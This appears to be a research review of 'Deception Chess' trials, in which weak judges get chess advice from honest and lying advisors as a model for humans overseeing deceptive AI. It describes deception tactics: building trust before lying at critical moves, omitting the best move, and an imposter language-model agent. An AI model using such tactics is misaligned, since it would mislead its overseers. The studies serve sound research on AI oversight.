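The second judge, Max, was new to chess. Conor was the honest advisor, and Blake and Henri were the liars. All three advisors were rated roughly 1900 on Chess.com. They were probably somewhat stronger than the advisors in the first game, but the skill gap grew mostly because the judge was weaker. The opponent was Komodo 10, with an official rating of 1400, which Zane again considered inflated. As in the first game, the time limit was three hours and the discussion took place in a shared chat.

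Max, who had Black, was not used to chess notation. At move 2, the advisors suggested moving a pawn to c5 or a knight to c6, but he moved a bishop to f5, probably because he misunderstood. At move 15, they suggested moving a pawn to h6, but he moved a different pawn to g6. Zane and Conor explained some of the notation during the game.

Despite the confusion, Max, playing Black, kept the advantage he had gained when the bot gave away a pawn at move 5. Conor persuaded him to develop a bishop at move 14 before going after a pawn, and to play ...f6 at move 18. But at move 17, when Conor strongly recommended exchanging queens, Max instead made the knight move that Blake and Henri preferred. After the bot made another mistake at move 20, Max's knight took a pawn on c2 with check, which put him three pawns ahead.

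White moved the king to d1, leaving the two queens side by side, White's on f2 and Black's on g2. Max, playing Black, could take the queen or use his knight to take the rook on a1. Blake recommended taking the rook. Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Max, afraid of running out of time, immediately took the rook, and White took his queen.

Max could have taken White's queen first. White would have had to recapture, and the knight could then have taken the rook, putting Black eight points ahead by the usual count of piece values. Max instead played 22...Nxa1 and lost the queen, which left Black one point behind, with an exposed king and a knight that could not safely leave the corner. White gave checkmate on move 34.

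Zane mainly blamed the lack of time. Max often rushed his decisions because he feared running out of time later, and Blake took advantage of this. Yet the game used only a little over two of the three hours, so Max may have needed a better way to divide his time more than he needed extra hours. Before the games, Zane had considered giving the advisors four minutes per move to write their advice and the judge another four to decide. Four minutes would probably have been enough for Conor to show Max which piece White was about to take.

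Max had also misunderstood the rules and thought there was only one liar. After the game he said, correctly, that he was sure Blake had been lying. When told there were two liars, he picked Henri, again correctly, and gave himself a 90% chance of being right.

Max's mistake about the number of liars could have affected his moves. If only one of three advisors is lying, any two who agree must include an honest one, so following the majority makes sense. With two liars, the two who agree may both be lying, as they were when Max declined to exchange queens at move 17. Following the majority doesn't explain move 22, where he followed Blake over Conor's protest. Nobody recorded when he became sure that Blake was lying, but losing a queen on Blake's advice may have convinced him.

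### Finding the liar and finding the move

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Alex, about 800–900 USCF | Max, new to chess |
| Advisors | About 1500–1600 USCF | About 1900 Chess.com |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, perhaps 1200–1300 USCF | Komodo 10, officially 1400 Chess.com |
| Time used, out of 3 hours | About 2.5 hours | A little over 2 hours |
| Result | Win | Loss |
| Judge's verdict on the advisors | 70% that a liar was honest | Both liars identified |

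Alex won his game despite misjudging his advisors, while Max identified his and lost. A judge can succeed at one task and fail at the other because choosing moves and finding liars require different evidence. A good move depends on what will happen on the board, but finding a liar means working out whether someone gave bad advice on purpose, and honest advisors also make mistakes. Zane supported Qd5 sincerely, and Aphyer gave good advice for most of the game in order to deceive. Alex's record of who had been right could therefore mislead him about who was honest while still helping him choose moves.

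Max's case is less clear because he gave his verdict after he had lost, when naming the liars was easier than suspecting them in time to refuse their advice. Luck could also explain both verdicts. A random guess would have been wrong about Alex's last two advisors half the time, and would have named both of Max's liars one time in three. With one game of each kind, and people playing the advisors, the difference between the two results is a possibility to test in larger experiments.

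For the purpose of the experiment, choosing good moves matters more than suspecting the right advisors. Yudkowsky asked whether bad advisors could still leave a person better off, and Alex did well without knowing whom to trust. His approach would work less well if the advisors were much stronger, because a judge who can't tell good moves from bad ones can rely only on the advisors' reputations. Alex's trust in Aphyer shows that a liar can easily earn a good reputation.

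In both games, the honest advisor repeatedly wanted to exchange pieces when the judge was ahead. Zane recommended exchanging bishops at move 16 of the first game, but Alex followed Aphyer's advice and kept them. Zane's f7 at move 30 was another attempt to simplify. Conor wanted exchanges at moves 10 and 17 of the second game, and at move 22 exchanging queens would have won. Exchanges leave fewer pieces to set traps with, so a judge who is ahead and unsure of the advisors has good reason to favour exchanging. Five moments from two games are too few to establish a rule, but future judges could easily try this strategy.

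### Is a confused judge a flaw in the experiment?

Zane said that confusion over notation and rules, along with the short time limit, made the second result harder to interpret. One reader objected that these difficulties were part of the problem the game was meant to model. The reader argued that people who rely on AI systems to make AI safe will also be confused, short of time and unsure of the rules, and will make mistakes in code and algebra that could ruin the work even if every advisor were honest. The reader thought that good advisors should anticipate and prevent such mistakes, and that an experiment should measure whether they can.

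Another reader, Bezzi, accepted this point about time but not about notation. Bezzi argued that nearly every legal move is terrible in most chess positions, so a beginner who keeps playing moves they didn't intend will lose even with three honest advisors. Bezzi compared making such a person the judge to asking a grandmother who has never written code to complete a difficult programming task with AI help, and said nobody would put her in charge of making AI safe. The first reader replied that everyone alive today may understand the skills needed to control a superintelligent system about as well as the grandmother understands programming, and that her programming task might even be a better test than chess.

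Zane mostly agreed with Bezzi. He had not intended the confusion, and he thought the people in charge of a real project would know what they wanted, even if they did not know how to get it. A beginner unsure of the rules may not know what counts as success.

Games with three honest advisors and the same kind of judge would settle much of this. If beginners lose those games too, notation and inexperience are enough to explain a loss. If they win with honest advisors and lose when two are liars, the lies are responsible. Before the first game, a reader had suggested such games for a different reason, because even honest advisors can hurt a judge who mixes their plans, for example by playing one advisor's opening and then following another's plan. The games would also show whether liars make teaching harder. Three honest advisors would probably stop after the first misunderstanding and take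 a few minutes to explain notation. With liars present, an honest advisor might not dare to suggest a pause, or the judge might suspect a trick.

Notation explains less about Max's game than the dispute might suggest. He lost no pieces through his two known slips, and he was winning when he took the rook. The shortage of time is a better explanation, and both readers considered it a fair part of the test.

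### When only general principles are left

The wider skill gap worried Zane for another reason. In the second game, the advisors could hardly discuss lines longer than one or two moves with Max, so they argued from general strategic ideas, which made it harder for Conor to justify his suggestions. One reader took this as a reason to doubt AI debate altogether, arguing that when the gap is wide enough, the judge can't see the details of the position that should decide between competing principles.

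This account is plausible for the quieter decisions. At move 17, Conor could say that exchanging queens is wise for the side that is ahead, and the liars could say that an active knight is worth more. A beginner can't tell which principle matters more in that position. But even a beginner could have caught the blunder that lost the game without weighing principles, since Max needed only to see that White could take his queen. The game would have been much better evidence for the argument if he had lost slowly through a series of plausible strategic choices.

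The first game suggests that discussing longer lines doesn't fully solve the problem either. Alex's advisors could discuss several moves ahead, but Zane still misjudged d6 and Qd5. Following a line protects a judge only against errors that someone in the conversation has found. Land observes that weak players' comments on chess tend to be true but miss the most relevant point. In his example, someone praises a knight move because it develops a piece and attacks a pawn, without noticing that the opponent can take the other knight. He adds that this happens at every level, and that stronger players see things he misses.

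### Why there were only two games

Zane meant these games as trials. He hoped to run longer games with more people, and someone had contacted him about applying for a grant. One reader recommended several games of 20 to 30 minutes instead of one long game, expecting judges to consult their advisors only at critical moves. Zane replied that giving and weighing advice takes too long for such short games.

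Finding advisors was the main difficulty. LordWilmgaddark wrote that few people had signed up, and especially few who were good enough to advise. In *Suggestions for chess puzzles*, Zane asked for isolated positions that advisors could comment on anonymously, which would take much less of everyone's time. LordWilmgaddark later reported that the organiser had cancelled the project.

Zane later wrote that he "never actually got beyond organizing two games". He thought it should now be possible to automate the experiment by giving all five roles to language models with access to chess programs of different strengths. That would solve the shortage of advisors and allow hundreds of games, but it would replace the human judge whose ability Yudkowsky had wanted to test. Land has described a variant in which a human player considers only particular moves in set positions, sometimes with no deceiver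 among the advisors.

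## Written debates over single positions: choosing between two recommended moves

A full game of Deception Chess took a judge and three advisors two hours or more, and only a few of its moves gave a liar a real chance to do harm. Single positions take less effort to test. Willis, who had suggested them to Zane, posted his own test, *AI debate*, on 22 November 2023 (the date in the forum's *Chess* index). It had two positions, each with two advisors who recommended different moves and argued for them in writing. Willis wrote the arguments for all four advisors.

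Engines or language models could now take over those parts. But searches up to October 2026 found no study from 2024 to 2026 in which people chose between honest and deceptive chess recommendations from such systems. The searches covered mostly research preprints, so they could have missed a study in a psychology journal. Ciancarini and Pareschi provide some independent support. They classified 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026 by what they evaluated, and none of their ten categories concerns deceptive advice. Only seven of the 84 evaluated how well people and machines work together, and none of those seven studied language models. Ciancarini and Pareschi warn that they may have missed work published outside the main databases, as Zane and Willis's was.

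Suitable machine advisors are starting to appear. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) sets three standards for an explanation: the recommended move should be close to the best one, accurate lines should show why it beats the alternatives, and the prose should be fluent with few invented details. A deceptive advisor would have to recommend a bad move while appearing to meet all three. The paper measures playing strength and whether the lines contain mistakes, but these measurements don't show whether a weaker player chooses better after reading the explanations.

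The closest experiment with a deceiver is still *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, in which language models voted among themselves. Unlike the human trials, it includes a comparison that separates the damage done by lies from the damage done by honest mistakes. Replacing one of the four agents with a weak but honest player lowered the median evaluation from +1.98 to +0.91 pawns, a change small enough to be due to chance. When an imposter replaced that agent instead, the group ended up losing.

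### The fixed debate: a quiet queen move or an exchange

In Willis's first position, the reader plays Black and can either exchange queens with ...Qxb5 or play ...Qc5 and leave the exchange to White. The advisors wrote everything in advance, so readers could not question them.

Advisor A wanted to follow ...Qc5 with the pawn move ...c6, driving White's queen away from b5. Black's bishop could then settle on b3 and secure the d-file for Black's rooks. If White exchanged queens on c5 instead, Black's knight would recapture and reach a better square. Advisor B called the plan too slow, arguing that White would challenge the d-file with Rfd1. Then ...c6 would lose a pawn, because after an exchange of rooks White's queen could take on b7 and attack a knight.

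Advisor A replied that B had cut the line short, and continued it to a queen endgame that Black should win. For readers who could not follow that far, A added a simpler alternative and the general argument that a white queen on b7 would be too far away to defend its king.

Advisor B's case for ...Qxb5 was easier to follow. B argued that White would recapture with a pawn and have doubled pawns (two on the same file), while Black's knight would get an ideal square on c5. A objected that the recapture made White's pawn safer, since Black's knight would no longer attack it, and that White's knight could block the d-file from d5. B answered that the blocked file didn't matter because once Black exchanged White's knight, White's pawns would restrict White's own bishop, and Black would have a strong knight against a weak bishop.

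Advisor A was the honest one, because ...Qc5 is the stronger move. Willis explained afterwards that Black is also better after ...Qxb5, but he would expect White to hold a draw. He gave no evaluation in pawns for either move.

### Three of five chose the weaker move

Five people gave a clear answer.

| Rating | Choice | Main reason | Stronger move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2100 USCF | ...Qxb5 | The exchange looked natural, and A's objections to it seemed wrong | No |
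| 1900 Chess.com | ...Qxb5 | White gets doubled pawns, and A's first objection seemed weak | No |
| About 1450 Chess.com | ...Qxb5 | Could not verify A's long line and came to distrust A | No |
| About 1400 Chess.com | ...Qc5 | B had not considered all of White's replies | Yes |
| Not given | ...Qc5 | ...Qxb5 looked like the move a human would think of | Yes |

The two players with the highest stated ratings both chose the weaker move. Five people choosing by coin toss would get three or more wrong half the time, so we can't conclude from the tally that the liar was persuasive or that the explanations helped. The respondents' written reasons are more informative.

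The player rated 2100 had missed an important point in favour of ...Qc5, that a black bishop on b3 would attack White's pawn on a4. Advisor A had mentioned this, but only in a few words at the end of a paragraph that began with the longest line in the debate. The player remembered the bishop move only as a way to control the d-file. Willis later thought the explanations had not conveyed how dominant Black becomes once the bishop reaches b3.

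The respondent rated about 1450 had first picked a third move, ...Nc5, without help. After checking with Stockfish, this respondent thought that both recommended moves were probably better. Ciancarini and Pareschi define the gain from assistance as

gain = P(H + A) − P(H),

where P(H) is how well the human does alone and P(H + A) is how well the human does with AI help. For this one decision the gain was probably positive, even though the judge followed the liar, because the liar's move was a decent one. None of the other respondents reported choosing a move before reading the debate, so nobody can calculate a gain for them.

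### Different readings of the same clues

Neither advisor had mentioned that White could answer ...Qxb5 by recapturing with a knight instead of a pawn. The respondent rated about 1400 saw this as a reason to distrust B. The 2100-rated player also found the omission strange, but worked out that Black would be fine after the knight recapture and chose B's move. Willis had left the recapture out to keep the text short.

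Respondents also drew opposite conclusions from how natural the moves looked. The 2100-rated player thought ...Qxb5 natural and ...Qc5 artificial, and counted this in favour of ...Qxb5. The respondent who gave no rating had the same impression but guessed, with about 60% confidence, that Willis had thought of the natural move himself and that a computer had then found a better one. This respondent correctly chose ...Qc5, although Willis said the line they gave to show that ...Qxb5 was bad for Black contained a mistake.

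The 1450-rated respondent first sided with A, whose move was closer to their own idea. They then noticed that A's line left out a strong bishop move, ...Bc4, and wondered why White could not take the undefended knight on a6. Stockfish later confirmed that ...Bc4, which A had missed, was the best move. But taking the knight would have let Black force checkmate in two moves. A stronger player may not think such a capture worth mentioning, but leaving it out can look like concealment to a judge who cannot see the checkmate.

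After examining A's argument, the respondent was too tired to study B's as closely. They suspected that they would have distrusted B instead if they had read B's argument first. Since A was honest, the extra scrutiny led them to distrust the better advice. The respondent suggested finishing the objections and replies about one move before starting on the other. This would make the debate easier to follow, although a judge would still need to save some effort for the second move.

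Long lines helped neither side much. The 1900-rated player could not follow the longest one mentally and doubted that it mattered, because the position could develop in too many other ways. The player eventually relied on their own view of the pawns. Willis concluded that he should have given more lines, and shorter ones.

### The open debate: questions without rebuttals

In the second position, with White to move, Advisor C recommended h3 and Advisor D recommended h4. Willis revealed afterwards that h3 keeps an advantage of about two pawns and h4 leaves White about two pawns worse, so C was honest and D was deceptive. Readers could question both advisors, and Willis told them that at least one was lying. Each advisor answered only its own questions and did not respond to the other's answers.

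The 1450-rated respondent questioned both advisors at length. They first asked C about a detail of its plan for the rooks, then showed it a different position and asked whether White was in trouble there. White's pawn already stood on h4 in that position, which could have arisen from following D's advice, so the respondent was using C to check D without saying so. C said White stood well and explained why Black had no active plan. This answer from the honest advisor made the liar's move look safer.

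The respondent then asked D about two replies to h4. The first was ...Ne4, which led to a line where Black gives check and White's king looks exposed. D answered that White would have extra material and would soon be attacking, and that exchanging the knight on e4 was simpler still. The second was ...Qxh4, taking the pawn. D said that White would then play g5, force the queen back and get a crushing attack.

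Next, the respondent asked how Black could hold the position if White played C's move, h3, and Black again answered ...Ne4. D gave a sample line and conceded that White would still be more comfortable, but claimed that Black could hold with accurate play. This was false. Willis later explained that White can exchange the knight and reach winning endgames because Black's bishop is so bad. D had recommended the same exchange after h4, so the respondent could have asked, without calculating any deeper, why it would work after h4 but not after h3.

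### A bluff about two other moves

The respondent then said they trusted neither advisor and would play their own move, either g5 or Kh1. They demanded a quick verdict from both on which was better. C repeated that only h3 gave White an advantage, called both alternatives roughly equal, and slightly preferred Kh1 because its tactics were simpler. D preferred g5 but said it would work much better after h4.

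Willis had guessed that this was a bluff, and because he wrote both parts, he assumed that both advisors would guess it too. The respondent later devised a better version, in which they would announce the bluff and then use a random draw to give themselves a one-in-three chance of ignoring both recommendations. The advisors would then have to take the question seriously. The choice of moves was another weakness. Willis gave both g5 and Kh1 an evaluation of 0, so a liar gained almost nothing by recommending the wrong one. For the test to work, one move would have to be much worse than the other, and the judge would have to know enough to choose such a pair.

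C's answer contained a useful clue. D had defended h4 with the series of checks that wins material if Black captures with ...fxg4. C went through nearly the same series after Kh1 and still judged Black slightly better. The respondent did not ask C whether Black would also be slightly better after h4.

They chose h4, with about 75% confidence that D was the trustworthy advisor, and thought more time could have raised this to about 85%. When Willis revealed the answer, they checked the position with Stockfish and realised that all their traps had concerned ...Ne4 and similar replies. They had never questioned ...fxg4, the reply that made h4 a blunder.

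Questioning ...fxg4 might not have been enough. Even after following the engine for six moves by each side, the respondent could not see why Black was winning. Willis pointed out that asking C about D's tactics would have exposed a disagreement, but that the respondent would still have had to decide whom to believe. Asking would probably have lowered the respondent's confidence in h4, but it might not have changed their choice.

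The respondent concluded that they had been far too confident. Their confidence rested on many answers about a reply Black did not need to choose, which is better evidence of overconfidence than the mistake itself. One mistake at 75% confidence does not prove overconfidence, because a judge whose confidence is accurate will be wrong one time in four at that level.

In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, C could have responded to D directly and might have raised ...fxg4 at once. Willis's rule prevented that, so the result is better evidence about a judge questioning two advisors separately than about debate. The respondent rated about 1400 leaned towards C without asking any questions, because D had not discussed ...Qxh4. But D had an answer to that move, so this was another correct choice made for a doubtful reason.

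### A small margin, one author and a missing knight

Willis acknowledged that the two moves in the fixed debate were too close in strength. Someone who chose ...Qxb5 still got a good position, so the three wrong answers are poor evidence that a deceptive advisor can do serious harm. The moves in the open debate differed by four pawns, so a wrong choice there mattered, but only one person questioned those advisors and reached a final decision.

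Willis wrote both sides of the debate, which created another difficulty. Advisor A's criticism of ...Qxb5 was his own sincere opinion, and two respondents considered it weak. His test cannot show whether the truth was hard to explain or he explained it badly. He also told the 2100-rated respondent that they were a better player than he was, and asked them to stay out of the open debate in case they solved it for everyone. For that respondent, the "AI" had an engine's verdict but did not understand chess better than the judge.

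The open debate's position was also wrong at first. White's knight on e5 was missing, although the advisors argued as if it were there, so D's main tactical line was impossible on the board that early readers saw. Willis restored the knight after a respondent reported the mistake.

Willis also changed the conditions, first asking readers to avoid moving the pieces if they could, then advising them to use an analysis board when the lines proved too difficult. Judges have a much easier task when they can play through a line on a board instead of imagining it.

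The respondent who guessed that the less human-looking move was correct worried that guessing this way would invalidate their result. Willis had adapted the position from a book of strategic exercises and had not considered that readers might reason about how he chose it. A larger set of positions would help if the more human-looking move were correct in about half of them, because judges would then gain nothing by guessing the author's habits.

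### Zane's criteria for suitable puzzles

In *Suggestions for chess puzzles*, Zane recommends giving judges isolated positions in which one move is clearly better than all the others and preferably decides the game. The advisors, who averaged roughly 2000 USCF, should almost always be able to find that move, but the judge should be unable to find it alone.

The experiment has a baseline because it requires a judge who would fail without advice. A judge who already knows the answer can ignore the arguments, so a correct choice doesn't show whether the advice helped. If the judge would otherwise have to guess between two recommended moves, a success rate well above half suggests that something in the arguments helped. The organiser would still have to check that judges of the same strength fail without advice.

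Zane preferred positional problems because a judge can often verify a tactical solution. He planned to mix in a few unlabelled tactical ones so that judges would not know when to look for a forced win. The fixed debate fails his first criterion because both moves are good. The open debate meets it because only h3 gives White an advantage. The open debate also shows that a tactical claim can be hard to verify. D's line was concrete and won material, but the respondent could not see why the final position was bad.

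The criteria are hard to satisfy together. A move that decides the game often does so through tactics, which may make the choice too easy for the judge. A subtle positional move may be too hard for advisors who cannot use an engine. One reader recommended endgame studies, composed positions in which one side must find a precise way to win or draw. The reader warned that most are extremely difficult, even for players rated 2000, although the advisors could look up the solutions. An honest advisor who knew the solution might still be unable to explain it to a much weaker player.

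Zane also asked people to send him suggestions privately, because future judges could read the forum. Judges can now analyse any position with a free engine, so an unsupervised online test also depends on their honesty.

### Lying only at critical moves

Willis favoured single positions because he thought a game usually has only a few critical moves, and a deceptive advisor ought to lie on those. He compared this to cheating, where a top player would benefit greatly from a hint in a few positions and could play the other 90% of moves unaided. A whole game might therefore give researchers only about three lies to study, while the judge spent hours on moves where every advisor told the truth.

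How much a single recommendation reveals about an advisor depends on how chess games are decided. If a game consists of 30 independent, equally important choices, the difference in skill adds up 30 times over the game, while random variation grows only by a factor of √30. One choice then distinguishes a stronger advisor from a weaker one only 1/√30, or about 18%, as clearly as a full game does. Willis's argument fits a different picture, in which one or two blunders decide most games. In that case, ordinary moves reveal almost nothing, and a critical move can reveal nearly as much as a full game.

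Choosing positions in advance also deals with a problem Willis saw in full games. Players understand some positions well enough that even a top player would struggle to deceive them. A liar who had to lie in such a position would be easy to identify, and the judge could ignore that advisor for the rest of the game, so a sensible liar would tell the truth there and wait for a better chance to deceive.

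Zane thought the waiting made full games more realistic, because a deceptive AI might present a mostly sound plan with a few fatal flaws. A judge shown one carefully chosen position already knows that the decision matters and that someone is probably lying, but a judge in a full game has to discover both. If an advisor lies on three of the judge's 40 moves, over 90% of its recommendations are sincere. The 1450-rated respondent spent 20 minutes on one move, and doing that for all 40 would take more than 13 hours. The judge therefore has to save that effort for the critical moves, and may need an advisor's help to recognise them.

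Debates over single positions test whether a judge can resist a lie when looking for one, which should be easier than noticing a lie during a long, mostly honest collaboration. A failure on the easier test is still informative if the position is fair and the arguments are competent.

### Leaving out the best move

Land published his own format, also called Deception Chess, on 1 January 2024. He describes it as a place to test ideas about deception, with discussion limited to the quality of particular moves in set positions. The organiser hides a "perfect" answer and reveals it soon afterwards. Land expected the most useful evidence to come from the judge's account of the experience, including how easy the advice was to assess and whether deceptive advice looked different.

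Getting the answer quickly lets the judge learn from each position before the next. In a full game, the judge may never find out which recommendation caused a loss. Land also suggested that some rounds might contain no deceiver, so a judge who assumed someone must be lying would sometimes reject good advice. Comparing those rounds with the others would show how much suspicion harms the judge's choices.

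The hidden answer is especially useful against the tactic Land described in October 2023, in which a deceiver recommends a weak move over even weaker ones and ignores the best. In Willis's open position, for example, an advisor could recommend Kh1, compare it only with h4 and never mention h3. The comparison would be accurate, since Kh1 leaves the position level and h4 leaves White two pawns worse. A judge could verify every claim and still play Kh1, giving up the two-pawn advantage that h3 offers.

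Cross-examination is less effective here because there may be no false statement to expose. The judge would have to ask what other moves the advisor had considered, and a deceiver could name more weak ones. The tactic is most dangerous when the judge hears only one advisor, since nobody else can name h3. Another defence is to give the judge a list of moves that includes the best one. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Stockfish supplied such a list of four moves each turn, so the imposter had to argue against a best move that everyone could see.

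Scoring should also account for better moves that neither advisor recommended. If an experiment asks only which of two recommended moves is better, a judge who prefers Kh1 to h4 gets full marks even if neither is the best move available. Comparing the choice with the best available move shows how much it lost. But Land has pointed out that engines call a drop from +7.5 to +5 a blunder, although either evaluation means an easy win. Strong human players who are two pawns ahead in a queen endgame would rather exchange queens than win a third pawn, because the exchange leaves the opponent fewer chances. Scoring judges only by pawns lost would penalise this sensible caution, so an experiment should also record whether the choice changed the likely result of the game.

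## Tournament players offered advice from stronger and weaker players

Judging the effect of lies in the deception trials requires knowing how well chess players use honest advice. The most direct evidence comes from Lebanon, where Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, tested 102 tournament players in the summer of 2023. The players saw answers from one strong and one weak human advisor, both of whom were trying to be right.

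### Twenty positions and a chance to revise

The players estimated the evaluation of 20 positions from real games. In every position, an engine rated one side as ahead by either 0.7 or 2.4 pawns, so the possible answers were −2.4, −0.7, +0.7 and +2.4. Based on past games, the smaller advantage gives about a 60% chance of winning and the larger about 80%, counting a draw as half a win. An answer scored only if it matched the engine's, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

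Each player worked through two rounds of ten positions. In each round, they had eight minutes to answer, then received a sheet with one advisor's ten answers and had four minutes to revise their own. Each round used a different advisor, and neither advisor gave reasons. The strong advisor was an International Master, the title below grandmaster, rated 2335, and got 75% of the positions right. The weak advisor was an unrated casual player who got 15% right, which is worse than guessing.

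For 54 of the players, the sheet showed whether the answers came from the player rated 2335 or from the unrated one. The other 48 knew only that each was equally likely. The instructions did not include either advisor's accuracy. The researchers paid the tournament entry fee of about $5. They also drew one of each player's 40 answers at random and gave the player a $10 voucher if it was correct. First and revised answers had the same chance of being drawn, so players had a reason to take both seriously.

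The rated participants had an average rating of 1490. The rating formula gives the strong advisor an expected score of 0.99 per game against a player with that rating. The advantage was much smaller on single positions, where the strong advisor was right 75% of the time and the stronger half of the participants were right about 41% of the time. A judge who knows only that an advisor would win nearly every game should therefore still expect the advisor to be wrong fairly often.

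### Good advice helped much less than it could have

Bouacida and colleagues split the players by rating into two halves, the weaker of which consisted mostly of players with no official rating. Both halves improved by 9.6 percentage points after seeing the strong advisor's answers, the weaker from 32.9% to 42.5% and the stronger from 41.2% to 50.8%. A player who always copied the advisor would have scored 75%.

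Many players kept their first answer even when they knew that a strong player disagreed. When the advisor was known to be rated 2335, the weaker players kept their own answer in 47% of disagreements and the stronger players in 53%. Both groups did take some account of the advisor's strength, since they kept their answers more often, 79% and 84% of the time respectively, when they knew the advisor was weak.

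Suppose the correct evaluation is +2.4, the player says −0.7 and the strong advisor says +2.4. If the player compromised by averaging the two estimates, the result would be +0.85, which halves the player's error from 3.1 pawns to 1.55. But the nearest permitted answer is +0.7, which is still wrong and scores nothing.

When answers are simply right or wrong, the nearest thing to averaging is to toss a coin for each position and either keep one's own answer or copy the advisor's. The weaker half would then have scored

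½ × 32.9% + ½ × 75% ≈ 54%.

| With the strong advisor's answers | Weaker half | Stronger half |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 32.9% | 41.2% |
| Answers after advice | 42.5% | 50.8% |
| Coin toss between own answer and advice | 54.0% | 58.1% |
| Advisor's answer every time | 75% | 75% |

Flipping a coin to decide whether to copy the advisor would have more than doubled the weaker half's gain. The players gained about as much as they would have by copying the advisor on a random quarter of the positions. These figures combine players who knew the advisor's strength with players who did not and so had less reason to copy.

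In 12% of their disagreements with the known strong advisor, the weaker players moved closer to the advice without adopting it. The stronger players did so in only 2.5%. Compromising this way is sensible when estimating a quantity, but a judge in the deception trials has to pick a move and cannot choose one halfway between h3 and h4.

### Why the weaker players lost most

To measure how much players lost by ignoring advice, Bouacida and colleagues compared them with a simple policy of copying an advisor whenever the advisor is likely to be more accurate than the player. In the rounds with strong advice, the weaker half of the players fell 30 points short of this policy, and the stronger half fell 22 points short.

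Weaker players kept their own answers slightly less often than stronger players did, but each refusal hurt them more because their own answers were worse and the same 75% was available to everyone. In Lancaster University's *Why don't we listen to experts?*, Foucart says that stronger players were readier than weaker ones to take an expert's advice when doing so would help them, and that listening to advice may be what made them good. The figures support this only weakly. When players knew the advisor was strong, the stronger players adopted the advisor's answer in 42.5% of disagreements and the weaker players in 39.2%. When they did not know who was advising them, the stronger players adopted the advice less often, 15% of the time against 27%.

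The comparison with the copying policy has other weaknesses. The researchers had not planned it before collecting the data, and the difference between the halves was statistically significant only when players who knew the advisor were combined with those who didn't, not in either group alone. The comparison also overstates how much players lost by ignoring an unidentified advisor, because it counts only the round in which the advice happened to be good. Over both rounds, copying an unidentified advisor would have produced 45% correct answers, the average of 75% and 15%. The stronger half got about 42% right unaided and the weaker half 31%, so copying would have gained the stronger half only about 3 percentage points and the weaker half about 14.

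In their planned test, the researchers found no significant evidence that strong advice narrows the gap between weaker and stronger players, but their sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

They could not establish why players held on to their answers. A questionnaire about the desire for control did not predict who would do so. Committing to an answer first may have made it harder to abandon. Overconfidence may also explain it. Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* cites research by Heck and colleagues in which tournament players remained overconfident despite years of accurate public feedback. Bouacida and colleagues point out that ratings leave chess players in little doubt about who is better, but a player can accept that someone rated 2335 is far stronger and still feel sure about the position on the board. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI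 gives us access to plenty of advice* reports a study in which people had the same difficulty applying what they knew about a source to particular decisions, and tended to give their own judgement too much weight.

### Players may trust an engine more readily

The Lebanese players might have behaved differently if a machine had advised them. The researchers avoided engine advice because players have long treated engines as the gold standard. An experiment with about 300 players from 55 countries, summarised in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, suggests the opposite problem. In some games a program revealed the best move at certain critical moments, in others it only warned that the moment was important, and in the rest it gave no help.

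Players who saw the best move did better on that move, but took longer and made more mistakes on the moves that followed. One participant admitted getting lazy and trusting the program without calculating. A warning that didn't suggest a move helped less at the critical moment but also improved the moves that followed. Either kind of help was better than none, and for expert players the warning gave over 70% of the benefit of being told what to play.

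In the 2023 trials, humans stood in for AI systems as advisors, and it is hard to say which of these two patterns the judges would follow. The INSEAD result also means that honest advice can do harm that appears only later in a game, and a test that scores only the advised moves would not measure that harm.

### A partner suspected of sabotage

Hand-and-brain is a form of chess for teams of two. The "brain" names a type of piece, and the "hand" chooses a move with a piece of that type. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) paired 21 club players with an AI partner and let them choose their role on every turn. Kevin Yang, a US national master and one of the researchers, wanted to know when people trust an AI partner and when they take control.

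The partner was Maia, a program trained to predict human moves, including mistakes. It always played at a rating of 1500, while the participants' ratings ranged from 400 to 2200. They knew their partner was an AI but not how strong it was. After practising on four positions, each participant played one full game against a bot close to their own rating. The researchers tracked where the players looked and interviewed them afterwards.

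The teams won 13 games, drew four and lost four. Over 1,167 moves the players chose to be the hand 609 times and the brain 558 times, and they changed roles on about a third of their turns. In positions that were still undecided, the average move lost 0.79 pawns after a change of roles and 0.60 without one. The players chose when to change, so this doesn't prove that changing made them play worse. They may have changed when they were already confused, and their gaze wandered more widely over the board before a change.

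Yang reported in *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess* that the eight players in an earlier stage of the study changed roles more often in complex positions. Nargund and colleagues analyzed all 21 players and found no significant difference in how critical the position was before a role change.

The players rated their trust in their AI partner at 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. Winners rated it 3.4 and the others 2.4, a difference that could be due to chance. In interviews, one player described losing a knight because of an early move by the partner, then spending the rest of the game choosing pieces with which it could do little harm. Another could not judge the partner's moves but kept relying on it because it might be calculating further ahead. A third chose to be the hand only to see whether the AI would rescue an undefended piece.

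A few players began to suspect the AI of playing badly on purpose. One became convinced that it was deliberately getting worse as the game went on, and another concluded from its mix of good and terrible moves that it could play well but sometimes chose not to. In fact, Maia's mistakes were not deliberate but typical of a club player. Nobody had told these players to expect deception, but judges in Deception Chess know that two of their three advisors are lying, so an honest advisor's blunder should make them even more suspicious.

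### Why a deception trial needs honest advisors only

A judge can therefore fail in two ways, by trusting a liar or by rejecting honest advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. The result of a game with two liars and one honest advisor doesn't separate the two, because a judge may lose by believing the lies or by ignoring good moves that any of the advisors recommended.

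Success at resisting bad advice is just as hard to interpret. The weak advisor in Lebanon was wrong more often than chance, which makes that advisor a rough stand-in for one who lies some of the time. Players did only three or four points worse with the bad advice, a drop that could be due to chance. The same players also gained little from an International Master's advice, so they may have been ignoring advice in general rather than recognizing bad advice. When the players did not know who was advising them, Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that they could tell good advice from bad. The players saw only the suggested answers, and reasons might have helped.

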